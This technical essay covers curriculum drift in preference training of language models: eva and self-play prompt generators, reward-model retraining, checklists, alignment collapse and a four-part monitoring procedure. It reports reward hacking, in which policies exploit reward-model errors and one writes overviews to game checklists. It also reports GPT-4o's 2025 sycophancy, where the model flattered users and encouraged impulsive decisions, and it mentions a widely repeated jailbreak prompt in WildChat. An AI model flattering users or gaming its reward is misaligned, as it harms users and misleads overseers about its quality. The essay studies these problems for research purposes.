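Training on generated prompts can harm users even if the reward model is always right. A policy learns what works best on its training prompts. If some kinds of request are more common in training than in use, the policy can learn behaviour that suits those prompts but fails most users.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their example is a self-driving car that can't see ice on the road ahead. If a curriculum keeps choosing icy roads because they are hard, the car may learn to drive slowly even in good weather, when ice is rare.

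### How correct rewards can teach the wrong habit

Suppose many people send the request "Explain how vaccines work". Of these, 70% want a few sentences and 30% want a full page. A perfect grader knows what each person wants and gives 1 for an answer of the right length and 0 for any other. If the policy answers briefly with probability $s$, its average reward from these users is

$$0.7s+0.3(1-s)=0.3+0.4s,$$

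which is highest at $s=1$. Now suppose a curriculum raises the share of cases that call for a long answer to 60%. The average reward in training becomes

$$0.4s+0.6(1-s)=0.6-0.2s,$$

which is highest at $s=0$. The policy switches to long answers and satisfies 30% of real users instead of 70%, although every reward was correct.

The KL penalty softens this switch but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that writes short and long answers equally often, a policy trained on the users' mix would answer briefly 98% of the time and satisfy 69% of users, while one trained on the curriculum's mix would answer briefly 12% of the time and satisfy 35%.

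A curriculum that maximises regret tends to produce such shifts. While the policy answers briefly, its regret is 0 for people who want a brief answer and 1 for everyone else, so the procedure selects more cases that call for a long answer. Once the policy switches to long answers, the regret is on people who want a brief one, and the procedure selects more of those cases instead.

Jiang and colleagues observed this swing in a simple game. An agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of games but earns only 3 points, while a correct banana earns 10. Always choosing the apple earns 2.1 points on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3. A regret-based curriculum kept changing which fruit was correct, and its agent did worst. Agents trained on random games saw the right proportions but struggled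 to get through the rooms, and averaged about 1 point. A curriculum that controlled only the rooms and left the fruit at its true frequency produced the best results.

In a driving test with invisible ice, the drift went the opposite way from the car example. The regret-based curriculum gave the car less ice than random tracks did, probably because a car can score higher on an ice-free track and so can fall further short of the best score there. On test tracks with a realistic amount of ice, the car trained this way scored 543, compared with 581 for random training and 616 to 618 for two curricula that corrected for the true frequency of ice. The gap to random training could be chance, but the gap of about 75 points to the corrected curricula is too large to be chance. A developer who knows only a curriculum's selection rule may therefore be unable to predict which way it will drift.

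Changing how often each situation appears in training does no harm if the agent can tell which situation it is in and the curriculum includes them all. The best answer to "Explain how vaccines work in two sentences" is two sentences long, however often the prompt appears in training. The danger is greatest for vague requests, where the agent can't tell from the text what the person wants.

Ordinary preference training is partly protected when training prompts stop resembling users' requests. A fixed reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so the answer it scores highest doesn't depend on how often the prompt appears. Prompt frequencies matter directly if the grader knows what each person wanted, as users do when they rate an answer themselves. They also affect how the policy generalises. If most training prompts spell out a demanding task that deserves a long answer, a policy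 with limited capacity may start giving long answers to vague requests too.

### Where eva's prompts go

Eva, which rewrites prompts with large reward gaps, shifted Ye and colleagues' training mix towards mathematics and coding over successive rounds. This may be partly because eva draws prompts in proportion to their gaps, and in the original UltraFeedback prompts, the category with the lowest average reward also had the largest gap. For example, if a tenth of the prompts were about coding and their gaps were twice as large as the others', coding would make up 18% of the prompts drawn in the first round. If training then used only rewrites, and these kept the original prompts' subjects and gaps, the share would reach 47% in the third round.

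Real users send a different mix of requests. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) classified the first messages of a sample of English conversations with ChatGPT. Help with writing, including creative writing, accounted for 61.9%, coding for 6.7% and mathematical reasoning for 6.1%. More practice in coding may still be worthwhile if models are worse at it, but it leaves less practice in writing, the most common kind of request.

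The prompts also became more complex. Over three rounds, their average complexity rating from Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 2.90 to 3.98 out of 5, and their average quality rating rose from 3.18 to 3.73. But the quality scale counts depth, creativity and level of detail, so a two-word request would score badly even if thousands of people sent it every day.

An example from Ye and colleagues shows the change in style. The original request is for the code of a distributed transaction manager, with the instruction to "use pseudo code first". After two rewrites, that instruction has become "Initiate by formulating a step-by-step algorithmic decomposition in pseudocode". The fourth rewrite is a request for something else, a flowchart for managing small cloud services. Ye and colleagues also wrote a set of rewriting instructions that require each prompt to sound like a real person wrote it, but they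 did not measure whether this worked.

### A gain on one kind of request and a loss on another

In Language Self-Play, one model writes prompts as the Challenger and answers them as the Solver. The results provide some evidence that drift affects performance. Kuba and colleagues compared each trained model with the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which combines prompts from several smaller collections. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won. For Vicuna, a collection of open-ended conversational questions, the paper's text gives figures only for the runs that began with ordinary reinforcement learning.

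| Training | All prompts (%) | Vicuna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca prompts | 40.9 | 28.7 |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1 | – |
| Self-play with quality score | 40.6 | – |
| GRPO, then zero-sum self-play | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, then self-play with quality score | 43.1 | 46.3 |

Ties count separately, so parity here is a win rate of about 33%. All five models exceed that overall, but a higher win rate can also come from fewer ties. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is no better than the original.

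The first three overall results are too close to rank. With 805 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate near 40% by about 3.4 points either way. The rise from 40.9% to 43.1% when self-play followed GRPO is also within that range. Most of that rise came from the benchmark's 80 Vicuna questions, where wins rose from 23 to 37. Those 14 extra wins compare with a gain of about 18 across all 805 prompts.

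Kuba and colleagues suggest that the models did well on Vicuna because the Challenger's prompts were conversational and open-ended, like Vicuna's. But self-play made the GRPO model worse on Koala, a collection of queries like those people send to chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because their method favours structured, orderly prompts.

The quality score makes this explanation plausible. One of its seven points is for a clear, specific and well-structured instruction, and the Challenger's reward rises with the score. A hurried message such as "help w cover letter" would lose that point. Kuba and colleagues added the score because self-play sometimes degenerated, but it also discourages prompts that resemble many real ones. They did not test the explanation by varying only the prompts' style.

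Eva's drift did no comparable harm on Ye and colleagues' six tests of knowledge and reasoning, where scores barely changed. Even with the shift towards mathematics, the DPO model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only went from 24.56% to 24.26%. These results suggest that the model lost little knowledge, but the task is clear in all these questions, so they would not show whether the model had begun to misread vague requests.

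### How do real requests differ from generated ones?

Researchers can measure some of the differences using public logs. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with other collections, including Alpaca's model-written prompts and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a million conversations from a website where visitors try out 25 language models.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Average message length (tokens) | Turns per conversation | Languages |
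|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 20 | 1.0 | 1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 70 | 2.0 | 65 |
| WildChat | Users | 296 | 2.5 | 68 |

About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. Only 53% of the turns are in English, while 13% are in Chinese and 12% are in Russian. A curriculum that rewrites single English prompts gives the policy no practice in using a user's correction or answering in Russian. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that tests with self-contained tasks overestimate how well models do when users reveal what they want bit by bit.

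Real messages can be shorter than generated ones. The average in WildChat is high partly because some messages are extremely long (the standard deviation is 1,609 tokens). People write much less in search tools. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real search-assistant queries with three sets of synthetic ones. The real queries had a median of 5.5 words, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. Natural-language questions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same purpose had a median of 14 words.

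Synthetic queries can be close to real ones in average length but still differ in how their lengths are distributed. In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's keyword queries averaged 6.5 words, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2% of them were a single word, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. Models that play the part of a user are also more repetitive than real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) scored opening messages by their share of unique words, and real users reached 94.01%, compared with 74.42% for GPT-4o.

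Model-written questions can also leave out requests that have no good answer. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examined systems that look up documents before answering. The synthetic questions came from those documents, so the documents always contained the answer. Nearly half of the real questions needed live information or a refusal. Real users also kept asking about the same few pages. A system that returned the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on real questions but 0.233 on synthetic ones.

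These studies used prompts from general-purpose generators, not from eva or Language Self-Play. They show which differences a developer should check for, but not how large those differences are in any particular curriculum.

### Does practice with unrealistic users help real ones?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of realistic practice. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with different simulated users, keeping the judges, scoring rules and the assistant's starting point the same. The judges had access to the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the conversation, much like the policy in the vaccine example.

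Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different simulated users. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. In the evaluation, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable gain. The one trained with the fine-tuned model won 58.1% (95% confidence interval, 54.3% to 61.8%).

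This was not apparent from the training scores. In conversations with the role-playing user, the two assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, a gap of nearly ten points. The same judges gave all four scores, so a change of judges does not explain the gap.

Suh and colleagues tried more versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat conversations that they kept out of training.

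| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the untrained assistant (%) |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4 |
| Real opening message, then role-playing model | 59.9 |
| Role-playing model with a persona | 61.3 |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4 |

The second row is the most relevant to generated prompts, because it replaces the model's opening request with a real one. The assistant trained with real openings beat the one trained with generated openings 55.2% of the time (±2.8 points). The fine-tuned model wrote its own openings, so its remaining advantage must come from something other than real openings.

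Generated messages can therefore be useful for training if the generator has learned from real ones. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, while a larger fine-tuned model raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because both were built from the same log, but the study with human participants doesn't have this bias.

The kind of task mattered too. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-playing user, but there was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. This may be why eva's drift did so little damage on tests with fixed answers, and it suggests that researchers should look for harm in open-ended requests instead.

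Evidence from supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) built a training set mostly from WildChat prompts that produced better average results on nine benchmarks than several other sets, including one from Magpie. But the answers in these sets also came from different models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompts alone. In the same paper, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 13.44% to 41.00% depending on which of six models wrote the training answers.

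### Logs of real use have their own distortions

A developer could avoid drift by training only on logged requests, but a log covers only the people who used a particular service. WildChat's users came for free access to ChatGPT on a website popular with programmers. They had to agree to the publication of their conversations, which gave people with confidential questions good reason to stay away. By location, 21.6% of the log's users were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia and 10.0% in China.

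A few people can also have a large influence on such a log. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent 3,903 copies of one prompt designed to get round the model's safety training. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that more than half of the 15,000 conversations labelled as German begin with the same request for ten keywords. That request probably came from a few people or an automated script, but training a policy on the raw log would repeat it thousands of times.

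Users make many requests that a developer would not want a model to fulfil. At least one of two automatic filters marked 10.46% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, mostly for sexual content. One of those filters marked 6.05% of WildChat messages but only 0.01% of Alpaca's. Such requests can help teach a model when to refuse, provided the reward model scores refusal above compliance.

Removing names from chat logs does not fully protect users' privacy. Zhao and colleagues removed personal details from the WildChat conversations and replaced IP addresses with codes, but they acknowledge that researchers might still be able to link conversations from the same user. A developer who wants to keep track of what users ask for has to keep collecting this kind of data, because old logs go out of date. WildChat's million conversations end in May 2024, and about three quarters of them are with versions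 of GPT-3.5.

English makes up 78% of the turns in one large chat log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, but 53% in another, WildChat. Neither gives the true proportions for all chatbot users, and a developer's own customers may differ from both.

### When users' own feedback misleads

Real users can also skew training through the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

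The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

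OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

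This was mainly a failure of the reward, so it doesn't support replacing real prompts with generated ones. But it does weaken the idea that training data from real people is enough to keep a model useful. A rating given right after an answer measures whether the person liked it, and someone who wants encouragement to quit a job may like an answer that harms them.

OpenAI also found that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not given this use enough attention. Users' requests can become less like the training prompts even when the developer doesn't change those prompts.

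## What keeps generated prompts and their rewards reliable?

Developers can try to keep generated prompts close to what people ask, or to keep the reward model accurate as prompts and responses change. Researchers have mostly studied these aims separately. Experiments on controlling generated prompts tend to use questions with checkable answers, and experiments on repairing a learned reward model use fixed lists of prompts. A curriculum for preference training needs both, so most of the evidence applies to it only indirectly. The policies in these experiments are again small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

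### Keeping human prompts in the mix

The simplest safeguard is to keep training on some of the original prompts. In its middle phase, online eva normally takes half of each batch from the original prompts, and Ye and colleagues also tried batches with 25% and 75% rewritten prompts. The figures are Arena-Hard win rates, in percent.

| Training prompts in total | 25% rewrites | 50% rewrites | 75% rewrites |
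|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| 20,000 | 59.2 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| 30,000 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 |

Ye and colleagues consider the even split the most robust, but the differences are small and each figure comes from a single run.

The long runs also differ less than their rewrite percentages would imply, because eva uses each of its 10,000 original prompts only once. With 25% rewrites, the originals run out after about 12,500 training prompts and the rest are rewrites, while with 75% rewrites the originals last for the whole run of 30,000. In all three of the longest runs, roughly a third of the prompts are originals, so the setting mainly determines when the policy trains on them. The shortest runs are a better test, because their share of originals falls from about 80% to less than half across the settings. The win rate drops by only half a point.

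In an offline experiment, Ye and colleagues retrained the starting model on all the original and rewritten prompts together. It reached 59.8%, compared with 60.1% for eva's usual procedure, so keeping every original prompt lowered the score only slightly, if at all.

Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical requests, though, so it can't show whether the human prompts prevent drift from harming performance on writing tasks and vague requests. A developer who wants human prompts in every batch of a long run also has to reuse them or save some for later batches.

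### Anchoring questions to human examples

Mixing doesn't change the generated prompts themselves, but a developer can influence them by showing the prompt writer a few human examples each time, as Self-Instruct did, and continuing to do so while the writer learns. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with R-Few, a method that builds on R-Zero. Like Language Self-Play, R-Zero trains a Challenger and a Solver without any human data.

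R-Few's Challenger receives between zero and five human examples, chosen at random, before it writes a question. Its reward is highest when the Solver succeeds half the time, and drops when the Challenger repeats itself. The Solver trains on human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The paper also describes a term that rewards questions for resembling the human examples, but the reward formula doesn't include it.

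The human examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions found on the web. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a comparison model trained on the full collection.

| Training | WebInstruct questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
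| R-Few | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Without human examples, generated questions can lose variety. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. The measure later recovered, but mainly because the questions became much longer, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. R-Few's questions kept a steady length and variety while getting harder.

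The examples in the Challenger's instructions may not fully explain R-Few's results, because the method also adds human questions to the Solver's training, selects questions by difficulty and teaches the Challenger the required format beforehand. Yu and colleagues tested the method without some of its parts, but they did not test removing only the examples.

Examples also influence which subjects the questions cover. When Yu and colleagues drew the human data from a single field, scores tended to rise most in that field. Real user requests would therefore be the natural examples for preference training, and CoT-Self-Instruct already uses them as seeds. But R-Few has been tried only on reasoning questions, and its developers leave open-ended tasks to future work. A few examples may not be enough to keep a Challenger from exploiting a reward model's errors.

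### Grounding questions in web pages

Human examples show what a question should look like but add few new facts. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets facts from the web. The model starts with the name of a field and divides the field into narrower and narrower topics. Except at the lowest level, a program accepts a new topic only if it resembles the title of a Wikipedia article. The program then searches the web for the narrowest topics and filters and cleans the pages it finds. The Challenger reads a page and writes questions with answers, and the Solver must answer the questions without seeing the page.

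In WIST, the Challenger has information that the Solver lacks, so it can write a hard question and still know the answer. WIST also returns more often to topics whose questions the Solver gets right three to five times out of eight. It counts only the five latest results for each topic, since a topic that used to be hard may have become easy.

Li and colleagues compared the average scores of WIST, R-Zero and SPICE on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE takes its documents from a curated collection.

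| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

The curated collection worked better for the smallest model, perhaps because that model handles noisy web pages less well. The web's main advantage is that it covers fields that have no curated collection. When Li and colleagues changed the field to medicine, average accuracy on three medical tests rose by 1.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 14.8 for the 8-billion one and 10.0 for a 14-billion one.

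In preference training, a grader could use a web page to help check facts, but not to decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Li and colleagues say that WIST works best where a program can check answers reliably. When questions are based on pages that answer them, the policy gets no practice with requests that have no good answer.

### Retraining the reward model

Better prompts don't fix a reward model that scores responses incorrectly. The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses to current prompts and retrain the reward model on them. Ye and colleagues did not test this with eva, but they suggest that a mismatch between the reward model and the rewritten prompts may be one reason gains shrank from round to round.

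If people label some of the prompts with large reward gaps before training, eva's tendency to select reward-model errors could become a strength. Their comparisons would either confirm that a gap is real or correct the error.

Human labels are slow and expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse old comparisons. They give more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to write. If the starting policy $\pi_1$ wrote the responses and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, the weight of a comparison is

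$$w=\frac{D(x)\,\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{D(x)\,\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write each response, the pair counts nine times as much.

The method corrects for a shift in responses but not in prompts. The prompt distribution $D(x)$ cancels only because it is the same for both policies. If a curriculum had changed the prompts, the ratio of new to old prompt probabilities would remain in the formula, and any prompt missing from the old data would have no comparison to reweight.

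Ackermann and colleagues alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model with updated weights. They tested this on fixed prompts, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. On chatbot requests, the gain after three stages was only about three points.

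Much of the gain on summaries may come from measuring the KL penalty against the latest policy at each new stage, instead of against the original one, which lets the policy move further from the original. In a single-run test, this change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Because this makes the weights nearly equal, it would be useful to compare the method with a run that retrained the reward model without any weights.

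### More information for the reward model

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes as it processes a prompt and response. Their method, R2M, adds a small component that combines these values with the reward model's own representation of the text. Only this component and the final scoring layer change during training, which keeps the amount of computation low.

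With RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, R2M raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 28.4% to 34.5%. The win rate fell to 25.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, so the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, though the test prompts resemble its training data.

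R2M uses no new human labels. After each policy update, it trains the reward model to prefer the response it scored highest over the one it scored lowest, which can reinforce an existing error, such as a preference for long answers. In a summarisation experiment, retraining only the scoring layer on the reward model's own scores, without hidden states, cut the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, whereas R2M reached 81.6%. R2M also includes a loss term that widens the differences between scores, which could distort a curriculum that ranks prompts by reward gap.

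Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward where the models' scores differ. One simple rule is to use the average score minus the standard deviation. Suppose five models all give one response a 6, and give another 9, 9, 9, 5 and 3. The second response has the higher average, 7, but its standard deviation is 2.5, so its reward is 4.5, lower than the first response's 6.

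*Helping or Herding?* (2024) reports that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to detect. An ensemble could also help sort prompts in a curriculum. A prompt with a large reward gap could go straight into training if the models agree on which response is better, and to a human labeller if they don't.

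### Replacing one score with a checklist

Rewriting often adds conditions to a prompt, and reward models are poor at checking them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that grades each response against a list of yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. Small models write responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model makes the list from the ways those responses could fail, giving each item a weight. The large model then scores new responses from 0 to 100 on every item. If a program can check an item exactly, its result is averaged with the model's score.

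Suppose the prompt asks for a poem without the letter "e", and two items have equal weight: whether the response is a good poem, and whether it avoids the letter. A better poem that breaks the rule scores 90 on the first item. On the second, the program gives it 0 and the model gives it 60, for an average of 30, so its total is 60. A plainer poem that follows the rule scores 80 on the first item. On the second, the program gives it 100 and the model gives it 70, for an average of 85, so it ranks higher with a total of 82.5.

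The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on WildChat prompts, using different kinds of feedback to choose the preferred response. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model meets stated conditions.

| Feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
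| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Large model without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Large model with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only feedback that improved all five results, although Skywork's reward model did better on the two general benchmarks. The large model used with the checklists did much worse without them, so its size doesn't explain the gains.

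A policy can still exploit a checklist. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that tests whether the response addresses the request directly. Grading also takes a lot of compute. The large model scored each item 25 times to reduce noise, which took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Scoring each item five times took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

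These prompts were fixed and came from real users, but the method seems well suited to generated prompts. A model that adds a condition to a prompt could write the matching checklist item at the same time. Checklists are harder to write for vague requests, because the model has to guess what the user wants.

### When the policy shapes its own judge

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of removing them, which they call alignment collapse. This can happen because the policy finds responses that score too highly, and these responses then fill the reward model's new training data.

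In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true preferences. Such a model can't be accurate everywhere, even if people label accurately and mark overrated responses down, and the policy's responses determine where it fits best. A larger reward model could substantially improve the results of ordinary retraining.

Gauthier and colleagues treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. A policy that took this response into account would maximise, apart from the usual KL penalty,

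$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\big\rangle .$$

The influence $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if this response counted slightly more in its training. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward. Their product is positive if training on the response would raise the policy's future scores, and negative if it would lower them. Ordinary training leaves out this second term.

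The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues use a simpler one that considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If $U$ is the response's true value and $s$ measures how sensitive its score is to the reward model's parameters, the corrected reward is

$$r(x,y)-\gamma\,s\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one response scores 8 but is worth 5, another scores 7 and is worth 7, and $\gamma s=1$ for both. Ordinary training favours the first response. The correction lowers its reward to 5, so the second wins.

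The simpler term may be safer as well as easier to compute. The exact term rewards any response that would raise the policy's future scores, which could include a response that misleads the reward model about other responses. With the simpler term and accurate labels, an overrated response always loses reward.

In practice, nobody knows the true value, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the error by comparing two successive versions of the reward model. If a response's score fell after the last update, the earlier score was probably too high.

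They tested both versions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on fixed UltraFeedback prompts, using another 1-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. A larger model then compared answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

| Comparison with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction estimated from reward-model updates | 242 | 201 | 374 |

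The second result is weak evidence. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The first result is much clearer, but the version that produced it consulted the labeller when choosing among the policy's responses, which ordinary retraining did not do. Some of its lead may come from this extra information.

A curriculum gives the policy a second way to influence the reward model, because the policy's scores determine which prompts enter the training data. If all new comparisons come from prompts the curriculum selected, the reward model may become more accurate on those prompts and less accurate on users' requests. Labelling some real user requests in every round would reduce this risk.

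### A monitoring procedure

A team could look for these problems by taking four measurements before training and after every round. This procedure combines measurements like those some of the papers use separately, but none of the papers tests all four together.

The team needs a second reward model, built from a different base model and trained on different comparisons. It must never use this model to train the policy, select prompts or choose between versions of the policy. On each test prompt, both reward models score the current policy's response and the starting policy's. If the training reward model scores the current policy's response higher on a growing share of prompts but the second model doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the training reward model. Agreement between the two models is less informative, because both may give long answers higher scores.

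A fixed sample of real user requests shows whether the policy is getting better for users. In each round, people compare responses from the current and starting policies without knowing which is which. With 500 requests and no ties, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed. A kind of request that makes up 1% of use would contribute only about five prompts. The team should also measure the KL divergence on this sample, since the training penalty doesn't limit it there. The sample can't show why responses got worse. It will also go out of date, so the team should add a second sample of recent requests.

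To check the rewards, people label new pairs of responses to generated prompts, and the team measures how often the reward model's rankings match those labels. Both responses in a pair must come from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues use a similar measure, with a larger reward model in place of people. The team repeats the test on real requests. If accuracy is lower on the generated prompts, the reward model is less reliable on those prompts or on the kinds of responses they call for. With 200 labels in each group, only a difference of nine or ten points would be distinguishable from chance, and detecting a five-point difference would require nearly 700 per group. A separate test on prompts with large reward gaps would show whether the curriculum is selecting prompts that the reward model scores incorrectly.

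Accuracy doesn't measure whether the errors consistently favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones. It is also an imperfect guide to training results. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, ArmoRM was more accurate than checklists on average on RewardBench, but training with it gave worse results on all three tests of following conditions.

Finally, the team measures the distance between the generated prompts and recent real ones. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of category $k$ in the two sets, a simple measure is

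$$d=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k| .$$

If 60% of real requests are about writing and 10% about coding, while the generated set has 30% writing and 40% coding and the same shares of every other category, the distance is 0.3, so 30% of the generated prompts would have to change category to match the real mix.

Categories don't capture style, so the team can also train a classifier to tell generated prompts from real ones. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy on new examples means the classifier can't distinguish them. The team should compare prompts of similar length, because length alone can distort such measures, as it did with the variety of R-Zero's questions. Neither the categories nor the classifier can show whether a difference is harmful, and some unusual prompts may be good practice for the model.

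Together, the four results help locate a problem. If the reward model is accurate on real requests but not on generated ones, the team needs either new labels for the generated prompts or fewer of them. If it is accurate on both, but the distance has grown and people like the responses to real requests less than before, the training mix is the more likely cause. If both reward models score the new responses higher but people don't prefer them, the two models probably share a bias, and the team needs new human comparisons that expose it.
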